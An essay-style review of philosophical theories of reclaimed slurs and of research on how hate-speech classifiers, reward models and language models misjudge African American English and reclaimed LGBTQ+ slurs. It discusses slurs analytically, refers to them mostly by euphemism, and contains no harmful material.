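In *Calling, Addressing, and Appropriation*, Anderson (2018) later explained more fully why the friendly n-word is available to some speakers but not others. He rejects the explanations based on ambiguity, expressed attitudes and echo, and starts from Geneva Smitherman's distinction between calling someone the n-word and addressing someone with it. Calling a man the n-word labels him, while addressing him with it can be closer to greeting him as "brother".

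Anderson argues that only members of the relevant community of practice can perform the friendly act. A community of practice is a group of people who regularly do things together and develop their own ways of talking. Radical Philosophy's *How can a word be bad?*, a review of the book in which his chapter appeared, describes this as a matter of having the proper standing. Many acts require standing. In an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, a stranger who grabs the champagne at a ship's launch and shouts a name he chose himself hasn't named the ship.

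A community of practice isn't the same as an ethnic group. Being Black wouldn't automatically make someone a member, since plenty of Black people never use the n-word and don't want anyone to use it to them. A Latino man who grew up in the practice might count as a member, which would fit the reports Hom heard of Latino speakers using the reclaimed word without trouble. To apply the theory, a moderator would consider how an author and his friends habitually talk to each other more than the author's ethnicity.

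Anderson wrote only about the n-word. The review suggests extending his account to slurs for LGBTQ+ people, which looks easy enough for greetings between friends. The post about the bar is harder, because the gay man is describing a roomful of people without addressing any of them.

### Sounds and spellings

Lepore has since abandoned prohibitionism. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) summarises the theory that replaced it, which they set out in their book *Inflammatory Language*. They argue that the sting of a slur belongs to its articulations, the particular ways of spelling or pronouncing it. These bring to mind an open-ended cluster of bad associations that come from history and vary from person to person.

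Their main evidence is that harmless words can offend people when they happen to resemble a slur. An American instructor teaching a class about filler words used a Mandarin example, a word meaning "that" which sounds like the n-word. People were outraged even though he had announced the word beforehand. In Australia, Krispy Kreme withdrew an advertisement in which doughnuts replaced letters of "congratulations", because part of the result looked like a racial slur. Nobody in either case had used or even mentioned a slur, so nobody had expressed its meaning or broken a ban on the word.

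A word can be offensive in one written form and not in another. Chinese once had two identically pronounced characters for the name of the Yao people. One contained an element meaning "person" and the other an element meaning "beast", and only the second was an insult. Asterisks in the middle of an English slur soften it for similar reasons.

Stojnić and Lepore also argue that contempt can't be part of a slur's meaning, because a speaker can use the slur and deny the contempt without contradiction. Saying that something lasted two weeks but not a fortnight is contradictory, because "fortnight" means two weeks. But "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" is coherent, although it still sounds offensive to anyone who knows that "mudblood" is a slur in the Harry Potter books.

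This theory gives weight to spelling, which a text-only classifier can detect, but a moderator would still need to know who the author was. Stojnić and Lepore use the theory to explain why people argue over whether the "-a" form of the n-word is less offensive than the "-er" form. They also say that both forms are unequivocally offensive when outsiders use them.

Hom objects that racists have used "Monday" as a code word for the n-word. "Monday" has no ugly associations for most people, but a listener who knows the code will still recognise the insult. A classifier that had learned only which spellings are offensive would miss the insult.

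Antony thinks that articulations offend only because people recognise the word behind them. In her example, a New York policeman stopped the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser for lighting his pipe on the way out of the subway. The officer said that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone get away with it. Morgenbesser replied, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The officer apparently heard the c-word, and Morgenbesser ended up at the station, where a colleague had to explain the categorical imperative to the police. Antony suggests that the officer might have just laughed if he had realised immediately that Morgenbesser meant the philosopher.

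Antony's strongest argument concerns reclaimed slurs. A Black man and a white man can pronounce the n-word in exactly the same way, and a Black listener may take one as friendly and the other as an insult. Since the sounds are identical, the difference must come from what the listener knows about the speaker. Stojnić and Lepore reply that speakers can exploit or subvert the word's associations to signal solidarity. That may be true, but a listener still has to know who is subverting them, so the reply doesn't refute Antony's point.

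### Outsiders who reclaim and insiders who insult

Even if knowing about the speaker matters this much, a classifier can't reliably tell whether a slur is derogatory just from whether the speaker belongs to the group, since some members use it derogatorily and some non-members don't.

Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, argue that outsiders can reclaim slurs in special circumstances, so the usual restriction to in-groups is only an approximation. They distinguish between belonging to a group and being appropriately related to it. A straight woman who has spent years campaigning for gay rights doesn't belong to the group, but she might be close enough to it for her use of a slur to count as solidarity.

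Italians seem to be divided on who can legitimately use anti-LGBT+ slurs in a reclaimed way. In *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, Marra, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) put this question to 279 people, who could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | LGBT+ respondents (132) | Other respondents (136) |
|---|---|---|
| Only "LGBT+ individuals" | 16 | 12 |
| Only "anyone" | 9 | 25 |
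| Only "no one" | 9 | 17 |
| Several options | 98 | 82 |

The table leaves out 11 people whom the researchers couldn't place in either group. The LGBT+ respondents who ticked several options all accepted reclaimed use within a limited circle, typically LGBT+ people and those close to them. Only about one in eight LGBT+ respondents chose "LGBT+ individuals" alone.

That figure probably understates how many want to exclude outsiders, since someone could tick both "LGBT+ individuals" and "LGBT+ activists" while thinking of much the same people. The researchers, who included Cepollaro, also recruited through their own academic and personal networks. Still, the answers are hard to read as support for a strict rule. About 32% of the non-LGBT+ respondents said they had used such words with reclaimed intent, against 78% of the LGBT+ respondents, though their listeners may not have taken the words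 that way.

Group membership isn't enough either, since gay men can use the f-word with contempt for each other. One LGBT+ respondent would allow reclaimed slurs only from LGBT+ people who have accepted themselves and don't project their own shame onto others.

An in-group speaker can use a slur in its derogatory sense even while being kind. Herbert (2015), in *Precarious projects*, gives the example "Don't worry, you're not a slut". A woman might say this to comfort a friend, but it is only comforting if being a slut would be shameful. Herbert contrasts it with "You jerk, you stole that money from the Queer Resource Center!", where the speaker is furious but uses "queer" as the ordinary name for a group of people. A classifier that relied on the overall tone of each sentence would misclassify both.

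### When a reclaimed use misfires

People who disagree about whether reclamation works are often asking different questions. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2023), in *The successes of reclamation*, separate felicity from accomplishment. A use is felicitous if it counts as a move in the practice of reclaiming the word, and accomplished if it achieves what people reclaim words for, such as building camaraderie or undermining discrimination.

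The gay man's post could be felicitous without accomplishing anything. His friends understand that he is being affectionate, but they've heard the joke too often, and homophobia in the city hasn't changed. Even if a critic is right that reclaiming the f-word will never weaken homophobia, the post would still not be an attack on gay men. Felicity is what matters for a rule against hate speech, so moderators shouldn't have to work out whether a friendly post did any good.

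Herbert is concerned with uses that fail because the audience takes them as ordinary insults. She calls this illocutionary distortion, in which a speaker tries to do one thing with words and hearers take her to have done another. Her main case is SlutWalk, which began in Toronto in 2011 after a police constable told students that women should avoid "dressing like sluts" if they didn't want to be victimised. The more than 3,000 people who marched wanted to take the word away from people like the constable, but someone who knew only its old use could see women applying it to themselves and conclude that they accepted the label.

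Herbert thinks that keeping a reclaimed word within the group wouldn't solve the problem. Friends talk in cafés where strangers can hear them, and people carry habits of speech from one part of their lives into another. More importantly, activists who want to change what outsiders think of a word have to use it in front of outsiders, most of whom haven't yet learned the new convention. The speaker's identity can help the audience interpret the word correctly, but early on it may not be enough.

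The risks also differ within the targeted group. A number of Black women explained in an open letter to SlutWalk that they couldn't call themselves "sluts" without confirming an old and widespread idea of what Black women are. The slur targeted them as much as it did the white women who had started the movement. Herbert notes that the effort to reclaim "queer" had the advantage of being led by well-off white gay men and lesbians. PsyPost's *When reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* reports that few researchers have tested experimentally how overhearing a reclaimed slur affects people.

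Herbert argues that the way hearers take an utterance partly determines what it does, so a reclaimed slur that strangers hear as an insult actually helps keep the old prejudice going. This may be a good reason for activists to choose their audiences carefully, but it would be a bad basis for moderation, because judging posts by strangers' reactions would mean deleting the most posts from the groups that outsiders understand least. The same problem can enter a classifier through its training data, since annotators unfamiliar with a group may label a reclaimed slur by how it sounds to outsiders.

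### What a classifier would need

Under these theories, a classifier needs five kinds of input. Word sense is which established meaning the speaker intended. Attitude is what the speaker thinks of the people he is describing. Group membership is which group the speaker belongs to and, on some theories, his place in a narrower circle. Audience covers who reads the post and what they know about the speaker. The local norm is how people in that setting normally use the word and who they allow to use it.

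| Theory | Inputs | What to find out about the bar post |
|---|---|---|
| Hom: protest | Speaker's group, attitude | Is the author part of the crowd, and free of self-hatred? |
| Jeshion: new meaning | Word sense, speaker's group | Did he intend the friendly sense, and is it open to him? |
| Camp: perspective | Attitude | How does he talk about gay men the rest of the time? |
| Nunberg: affiliation | Speaker's group, audience | Which circles does he move in, and whom was he writing for? |
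| Bolinger: choice of word | Local norm | What do he and his friends normally call gay men? |
| Bianchi: echo | Attitude, audience | Is he mocking the insult, and can his readers tell? |
| Ritchie: "we" | Speaker's group | Is he gay, or do his friends count him as an insider? |
| Cepollaro: authoritativeness | Attitude, audience | Do his readers have good reason to trust him? |
| Anderson and Lepore: prohibition | Local norm, speaker's group | Does this community forbid the word, and is he exempt? |
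| Anderson: community of practice | Speaker's group, local norm | Does he belong to a circle that talks this way? |
| Stojnić and Lepore: articulation | Audience | What does this spelling bring to his readers' minds? |
| Antony: history of the word | Speaker's group, audience | What do his readers know about him? |
| Herbert: uptake | Audience, speaker's group | Will his readers apply the new convention or the old one? |

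Some of this information can appear in the post itself, such as when an author mentions that he is gay. But a text-only classifier can't distinguish between two posts with identical words, and we can calculate how much error this causes.

Suppose that a share *p* of a set of identical posts is reclaimed and the rest, 1 − *p*, is derogatory. A text-only classifier has to treat them all alike. If it flags them, it is wrong about every reclaimed post, so its error rate is *p*. If it leaves them up, it is wrong about every derogatory post, and its error rate is 1 − *p*. The best it can do is the smaller of the two:

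minimum error rate = min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Flagging posts at random doesn't help. If the classifier flags each post with probability *q*, its expected error rate is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which lies between *p* and 1 − *p*.

With 70 reclaimed posts and 30 derogatory ones, flagging everything produces 70 mistakes and leaving everything up produces 30. Flagging half of them at random produces 50 on average (35 reclaimed posts flagged and 15 derogatory ones missed). No text-only classifier can average fewer than 30 mistakes per 100 posts, even with a larger model or better training data.

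But an operator may consider one kind of mistake worse than the other. If leaving up a derogatory post counts as three times as bad as deleting a reclaimed one, the weighted total of mistakes is 30 × 3 = 90 for leaving everything up and 70 for deleting everything. The operator will then delete all 100 posts, although most of the people who posted them did nothing wrong. With these numbers, the operator will prefer deleting everything to leaving everything up whenever it considers a missed insult more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a wrongful deletion.

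Information about authors lowers the minimum number of mistakes, but not to zero. Imagine that gay men wrote 75 of the 100 posts, 68 of them reclaimed and 7 derogatory, and that straight men wrote the other 25, 2 of them reclaimed and 23 derogatory. A classifier given only each author's sexual orientation would make the fewest mistakes by leaving up the gay men's posts and flagging the straight men's. It would make 9 mistakes instead of 30, missing the 7 derogatory posts by gay men and wrongly flagging the 2 posts by straight men whose gay friends were happy to hear the word from them.

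## African American English scored as toxic

A text-only classifier can infer things about an author only from the writing, and dialect reveals a lot. Early classifiers treated signs that an author was Black as signs of toxicity, although the same signs could in principle help a classifier recognise reclaimed slurs. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested two sentences on Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, even though speakers of African American English use the second as an emphatic way of saying the first.

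### Guessing a tweet's dialect

Twitter accounts rarely state the owner's race, so researchers estimated dialect from the words in the tweets. Most used a tool that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with locations attached. Blodgett's team matched each location to census figures on the race of the people living there and trained a model to link words with those populations. The model estimates how likely a new tweet is to be in African American English, white-aligned English (the English associated with white neighbourhoods) or one of two other categories.

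Sap and colleagues assigned a tweet to a dialect if the model gave that dialect a probability above 80%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, instead averaged the model's estimates over all of each user's tweets, which gave them 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones.

### From annotators' labels to false positives

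The problem started with how researchers collected their training data. In 2017 Thomas Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary, and paid crowdworkers to label about 25,000 of the results as hate speech, offensive or neither. Some Hatebase terms are common in African American English, so the search returned an unusually large number of tweets in that dialect. The researchers told the crowdworkers to judge each tweet as a whole, whatever words it contained, but many still labelled tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word as offensive.

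Another widely used dataset, which Antigoni Founta and colleagues published in 2018, has about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Its annotators saw only the text. Nearly half of them were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues complain that nobody checked whether their location affected the labels.

Sap and colleagues found that the more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in Davidson's dataset) or abusive (0.36 in Founta's). In a simple model trained on Founta's data, the two words that most strongly predicted "hateful" were the singular and plural of the "-a" n-word. Such a model will flag many friendly tweets that contain either word.

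The classifier trained on Davidson's dataset predicted "offensive" for 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators hadn't labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. With Founta's dataset, the equivalent figures for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. When annotators had found something wrong with a tweet, the classifiers were more likely to predict that it was harmless if it was white-aligned.

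This problem does not show up in the accuracy figures. The classifier trained on Davidson's data correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. With a false positive rate of 46.3%, accuracy on the tweets in African American English could be that high only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of them offensive. So the 46.3% comes from a fairly small group of tweets. It also leaves out every harmless tweet that an annotator mislabelled as offensive, since flagging one of those counts as a correct decision.

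Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets, including these two, and ran it on the black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave black-aligned tweets the negative label significantly more often than white-aligned tweets. For example, the classifier trained on Davidson's earlier dataset labeled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned tweets.

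These are rates of flagging, and nobody had labelled the million black-aligned tweets as offensive or not. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in both dialects are equally toxic on average and admitted that they hadn't tested this. But only a very large difference in behaviour could explain the results, and even that wouldn't explain why "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%.

### Telling annotators the likely dialect

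Annotators may mislabel tweets because they don't know who is speaking, so Sap and colleagues tested whether telling them would help. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was also told the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Each tweet got five annotations per group. The annotators could tick a box if they thought the estimate was wrong.

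| What annotators saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English. Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly affected whether it offended the annotators themselves.

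The experiment didn't isolate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the extra instructions also told annotators that the "-a" n-word is considered harmless in African American English, or when Black people say it. Some of the change could simply be annotators doing as they were told. About three-quarters of them were white, and some may have worried about appearing prejudiced. The researchers had no independent judgement of what each author meant, so they couldn't check whether annotators had also started to excuse derogatory uses. Still, the results show that many "offensive" labels depended on facts the original annotators didn't have.

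### How much comes from reclaimed words?

Black-aligned tweets contain more slurs, which could explain the gap without any bias against the dialect's grammar. Davidson and colleagues found the "-a" n-word in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. For the b-word, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%.

The classifier trained on Davidson's earlier dataset labelled 4.9% of all black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of all white-aligned tweets as hate speech, a gap of 3.0 percentage points. By a rough estimate, tweets containing the "-a" n-word account for about two-fifths of that gap. The classifier labelled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets containing the word as hate speech, and 64.5% of white-aligned ones. Given how common the word is in each group, tweets that contain it and were labelled hate speech make up 1.3% of all black-aligned tweets (0.0225 × 0.578) and 0.1% of all white-aligned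 tweets, a difference of 1.2 points.

The n-word and the b-word matter much less to the broader gap. The classifier labeled 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones as either "hate speech" or "offensive", a difference of 13.8 points. Even if it flagged every tweet with one of the two words, those tweets could account for only about 3.5 points, or a quarter of the gap. That share would be higher if the counts missed plurals and other spellings. Some of these uses were surely derogatory.

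Sap and colleagues got a similar result by a different method. When they removed tweets containing the "-a" n-word from Founta's dataset, the correlation between African American English and "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38. Reclaimed slurs seem to explain much of why classifiers label this dialect hateful, but much less of why they label it abusive.

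In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on Davidson's and Founta's datasets. To test the effect of word choice, they then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 African American English tweets with milder words. For example, "You my n-word" became "you my man".

| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Rewritten tweets |
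|---|---|---|
| Davidson's data: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson's data: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta's data: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta's data: hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The words clearly matter, but the experiment can't separate reclaimed slurs from ordinary swearing because it replaced both. The remaining 64.1% isn't a measure of grammar either. In a check of 50 rewritten tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, and a classifier could still flag a replacement such as "butt". Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and also found that rewriting reduced the flags, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on which replacements they chose.

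To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed phrases typical of four grammatical patterns, such as "he be" for something he does regularly. Tweets containing these phrases got nearly the same labels as other tweets in African American English. With Davidson's data, for example, the classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each pattern offensive, compared with 28.5% overall. The researchers concluded that these patterns had little effect.

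That conclusion seems too strong. All the tweets were in African American English, so the comparison shows only that these phrases don't make a tweet score worse than other tweets in the dialect. Harris and colleagues leave it to future work to test how the same tweets would score with standard grammar. Their list also includes "gonna" and "wanna", which people of every background write. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six tools on tweets, YouTube text and interviews. Most were still biased against African American English after controls for grammar, type of vocabulary and meaning, which suggests that swearing isn't the whole explanation.

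### Is dialect a good stand-in for race?

One objection is that all of this measures dialect, which is a poor guide to race. Many Black Americans don't write in African American English, or do so only with certain people, and many teenagers who aren't Black imitate it online. Davidson and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that the tool might identify Black users partly by the same words that annotators dislike. The method itself would then produce part of the gap.

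Sap and colleagues checked whether the gap also appeared when authors reported their own race, using 5.4 million tweets that another research team had collected from 4,132 people, 374 of them African American. The classifier trained on Davidson's data gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for white authors. For a different set of tweets, sorted by estimated dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. The African American figure was therefore about one and a half times the white figure when race was self-reported, compared with about twice when dialect was estimated.

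Some of the shrinkage may come from the circularity that worried Davidson and colleagues. Some is probably dilution, since Black authors also write many tweets that look like everyone else's. Either way, the objection weakens claims about how much worse classifiers treat Black people, but does little to weaken the claim that they penalise a way of writing.

Dialect might occasionally be better evidence than race that a slur is reclaimed. In Anderson's theory, what matters is the circle an author talks in, and his habitual dialect is some evidence of that. But dialect is easy to fake in a single tweet, and a racist can add "finna" to an insult without belonging to the circle.

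### Why debiasing helped so little

Researchers tried to remove the link that classifiers had learned between dialect and toxicity. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for relying on features that reveal the dialect, and reported substantially fewer false positives for African American English. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) described that improvement in fairness as small and tried other methods on Founta's dataset.

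One debiasing method trains two models together. A small model receives only the estimated dialect, while the main model receives the tweet. Since the small model already accounts for anything dialect can predict, the main model should rely less on dialect. The researchers discard the small model after training. Another method keeps only the third of the training tweets that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that models learn shortcuts from the easy ones.

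| Training method | False positives, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Two models | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The last two columns use tweets from people who reported their race. Training on the hardest third reduced false positives noticeably, but the classifier still flagged Black authors 1.84 times as often as white authors, slightly worse than the original ratio of 1.74.

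Researchers had developed these methods for tasks where the labels were mostly right and the shortcut was an accident of how the dataset was built. In hate speech data, many of the labels are wrong, and hiding the dialect only leads a classifier to rely on other words that predict the annotators' reactions. The usual test of success is also misleading, because the test tweets have the same kind of labels.

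Correctly labelled examples are even scarcer for slurs. Zhou and colleagues tracked 553 test tweets containing slurs, outdated names for minorities, or words with a reclaimed use, such as "queer" and the "-a" n-word. Judging from their published scores, annotators had labelled only 14 of these tweets harmless. The original classifier flagged 12 of the 14, and the best debiased one flagged 10. It's hard to see how any classifier could learn what a reclaimed slur looks like from data that treats almost every slur as an attack.

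Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels this way, and when three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average. The ratio between Black and white authors fell to 1.53.

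But the translation avoids the problem of slurs by deleting them. One tweet said that an n-word needed anger management, and GPT-3 turned this into the harmless "That guy needs anger management". A contemptuous use of the word could get the same translation and the same new label. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that replacing words can change a sentence's meaning, and they warn against using their method on real platforms.

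### Equal treatment can still be wrong

A classifier could treat both dialects equally and still delete every reclaimed slur. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on Founta's data came close to this with the "-a" n-word. Among tweets containing the word, it labelled 91.2% of black-aligned ones and 93.0% of white-aligned ones as hateful, and almost all the rest as abusive. By the usual measure there was hardly any racial gap, but Black users would lose far more posts because they write the word fifteen times as often.

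The classifier trained on Davidson's dataset did a little better at telling the two groups apart, with 57.8% against 64.5%. The difference is in the right direction, and the words around the slur presumably helped. But it labeled most of the remaining tweets "offensive", so a platform that removed both categories would have deleted nearly all the tweets.

The opposite policy, never flagging the n-word in African American English, would miss some abuse. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBT people also face harassment from within the Black community, which may well be written in African American English. Davidson and colleagues discuss other researchers' proposal never to treat the "-a" form as offensive. They find this reasonable when Black users write the word, but ask what a platform should do when a white user says it to a Black user.

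None of these studies recorded whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, so they don't show how many reclaimed uses a classifier gets wrong. They do show that dialect bias and errors on reclaimed slurs are separate problems, and that fixing the first may not fix the second.

### Prejudice that doesn't show up when you ask

Developers train newer language models on human feedback, partly to stop them from producing racist text. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training also removes prejudice against a dialect. The researchers gave 12 models, up to a 2023 version of GPT-4, tweets in African American English and standard English, some of them matched for meaning. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".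 Without mentioning race, the researchers asked each model what a person who says this tends to be like, and compared how likely it was to continue with various adjectives.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top associations included "passionate" and "intelligent". When they gave it only text in the dialect, its top associations included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Overall, the models convicted hypothetical defendants who spoke African American English in 68.7% of cases, compared with 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

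Human feedback improved what models said about Black people when asked but had no significant effect on the hidden associations. This finding comes from comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which is a narrow basis for generalizing about human feedback.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of the dialect separately, including the habitual "be" and spelling "-ing" as "-in". Each made the models' associations more stereotypical. This is better evidence about grammar than the phrase lists of Harris and colleagues, because it compares text with and without each feature. But the study measured what models associate with a speaker, not whether they would flag the speaker's post. Guard models could inherit such associations, but the study didn't test any guard models.

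Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which developers use in training to score a chat model's possible answers. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted the prompts and answers into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 reward models became worse at picking the better answer, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the prompt and answers were in African American English.

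The reward models also gave lower scores to the converted text in general, but this may be partly because it was awkward. In an earlier evaluation, students who spoke the dialect rated text converted with some of these rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those pairs lacked the prompts that reward models normally take as input, so this test is imperfect too.

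All 17 models preferred a standard English answer even when the prompt was in African American English. Some users may be happy with that, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect. Users would have more reason to object to the lower accuracy, which could make a chat model less helpful and less safe for people who write in the dialect.

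## Reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs with the author's identity stated

When Sap and colleagues told crowdworkers a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race, the crowdworkers called fewer tweets in African American English offensive. An operator can give a language model similar information by adding a sentence about the author to the prompt. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps with slurs for LGBTQ+ people in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. Earlier tests had mostly given classifiers only the words.

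### Drag queens and test sentences

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, which rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade insults they don't mean, which linguists call mock impoliteness and see as a way of coping with hostility from outsiders. Perspective did not detect when a conventionally offensive word meant something different among LGBTQ people.

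The comparison is a little unfair because Jigsaw built Perspective to score rudeness. A drag queen who greets a friend with the b-word is rude on the surface, while a white nationalist can argue politely for an all-white country. Still, the comparison gives a good reason not to enforce a hate speech rule with a rudeness score. It also covers whole accounts, so it doesn't show how often Perspective misscores a reclaimed slur.

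*HateCheck* includes 81 test sentences with reclaimed slurs that a model should not flag. In December 2020 and January 2021, it tested Perspective, a commercial service called SiftNinja, and two of its own classifiers, made by fine-tuning the small language model BERT on Davidson's and Founta's tweets. All four got fewer than half of the 81 sentences right.

| Reclaimed slur | Sentences | BERT, Davidson's data | BERT, Founta's data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
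|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word, "-a" form | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F-word, long and short forms | 32 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| B-word | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| All | 81 | 32 | 27 | 23 | 15 |

The results depend almost entirely on which slur is used. Perspective correctly classified most of the sentences with "queer" or the b-word but misclassified all 51 sentences with other slurs, so it had probably learned how offensive each word usually is. SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful sentences in the whole test but still flagged every reclaimed slur except the b-word.

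The model could have got the 17 n-word sentences right without detecting anything friendly in them. Many of Davidson's annotators had labelled tweets with that word "offensive" rather than "hate speech", and *HateCheck* counted "offensive" as not hateful when training the model.

Each test sentence in *HateCheck* has to suggest by itself that the speaker belongs to the group, because the dataset doesn't supply an author. In its published example, a man boasts that he's "the freshest" n-word in the room. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) turned this pattern into a rule that changes a "hate speech" label to "not hate speech" if a model classifies the text as being about its own author. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), a successor with test sentences written by a language model, checks its reclaimed-slur sentences by testing whether they are about "myself" or "us".

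A classifier could do well on tests like these just by checking for first-person words such as "I". But it would still delete the gay man's post about the bar, because he never mentions himself in it.

### Reclaimed slurs on Reddit

Real comments are more varied than test sentences. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, collected Reddit comments containing the f-word, the n-word or the t-word, a slur for transgender people. They chose communities that support the targeted groups as well as hostile and general ones. Twenty annotators from varied backgrounds, working in pairs, sorted the comments into four categories.

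| Category | What it covers | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Contempt for a person or group | 20,531 |
| Appropriative | The targeted group's own, non-derogatory use | 553 |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | Quoting, discussing or objecting to a slur, recalling an incident, sarcasm | 16,729 |
| Homonym | An unrelated meaning, such as a car's transmission | 1,998 |

"Appropriative" means reclaimed. Most of the 16,729 comments in the next row are mentions. The researchers also divided the categories into 12 narrower ones. One kind of derogatory use is self-deprecation, as when a man agrees that he looks like an f-slur. A rule that excuses every slur whenever authors write about themselves would excuse this derogatory use too.

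Only 1.4% of the comments were reclaimed uses, even though the researchers had looked for them. The share was 0.16% for the n-word, probably because they searched for the "-er" spelling. Annotators also disagreed far more often about reclaimed uses than about any other category. Pairs of annotators initially disagreed on 68% of the comments finally labeled reclaimed, compared with 9% of those labeled derogatory.

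Missing context explains some of this. Kurrek and colleagues took 100 comments that annotators had labelled derogatory, all from a forum where trans people parody discussions of transgender topics. When they relabelled the comments after looking at each author's history and the rest of the thread, 44 labels changed. Parody is especially hard to label, so the error rate elsewhere is presumably lower. Still, a classifier that got those 44 comments right would have been marked wrong on them under the original labels.

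The researchers also ran 100 comments from each category through Perspective. Reclaimed uses and mentions scored about as high as derogatory uses. One man wrote that his crush made him feel "like a silly f-word all over again", and Perspective gave this a score of more than 0.93.

### The same sentence from two authors

Dorn and colleagues wanted sentences that people would judge differently depending on who wrote them. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter biographies. From these they picked slurs that seemed harmless in context but that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic.

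They then replaced each slur with a gap to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They filled each gap with eight words in turn, including "queer", the f-word, the t-word and a slur for lesbians, which produced 872 sentences. They called the dataset QueerReclaimLex.

Six transgender and non-binary people, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, annotated the sentences. Two of them judged each sentence twice, first assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and then assuming that its author did not. They could answer "harmful", "not harmful" or "uncertain".

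They judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when the author was in-group and 82.4% when the author was out-group. They judged in-group uses harmful more often when the author applied the slur to another person or to a group. They were more lenient when out-group authors quoted a slur, recalled an incident, discussed the word or objected to it.

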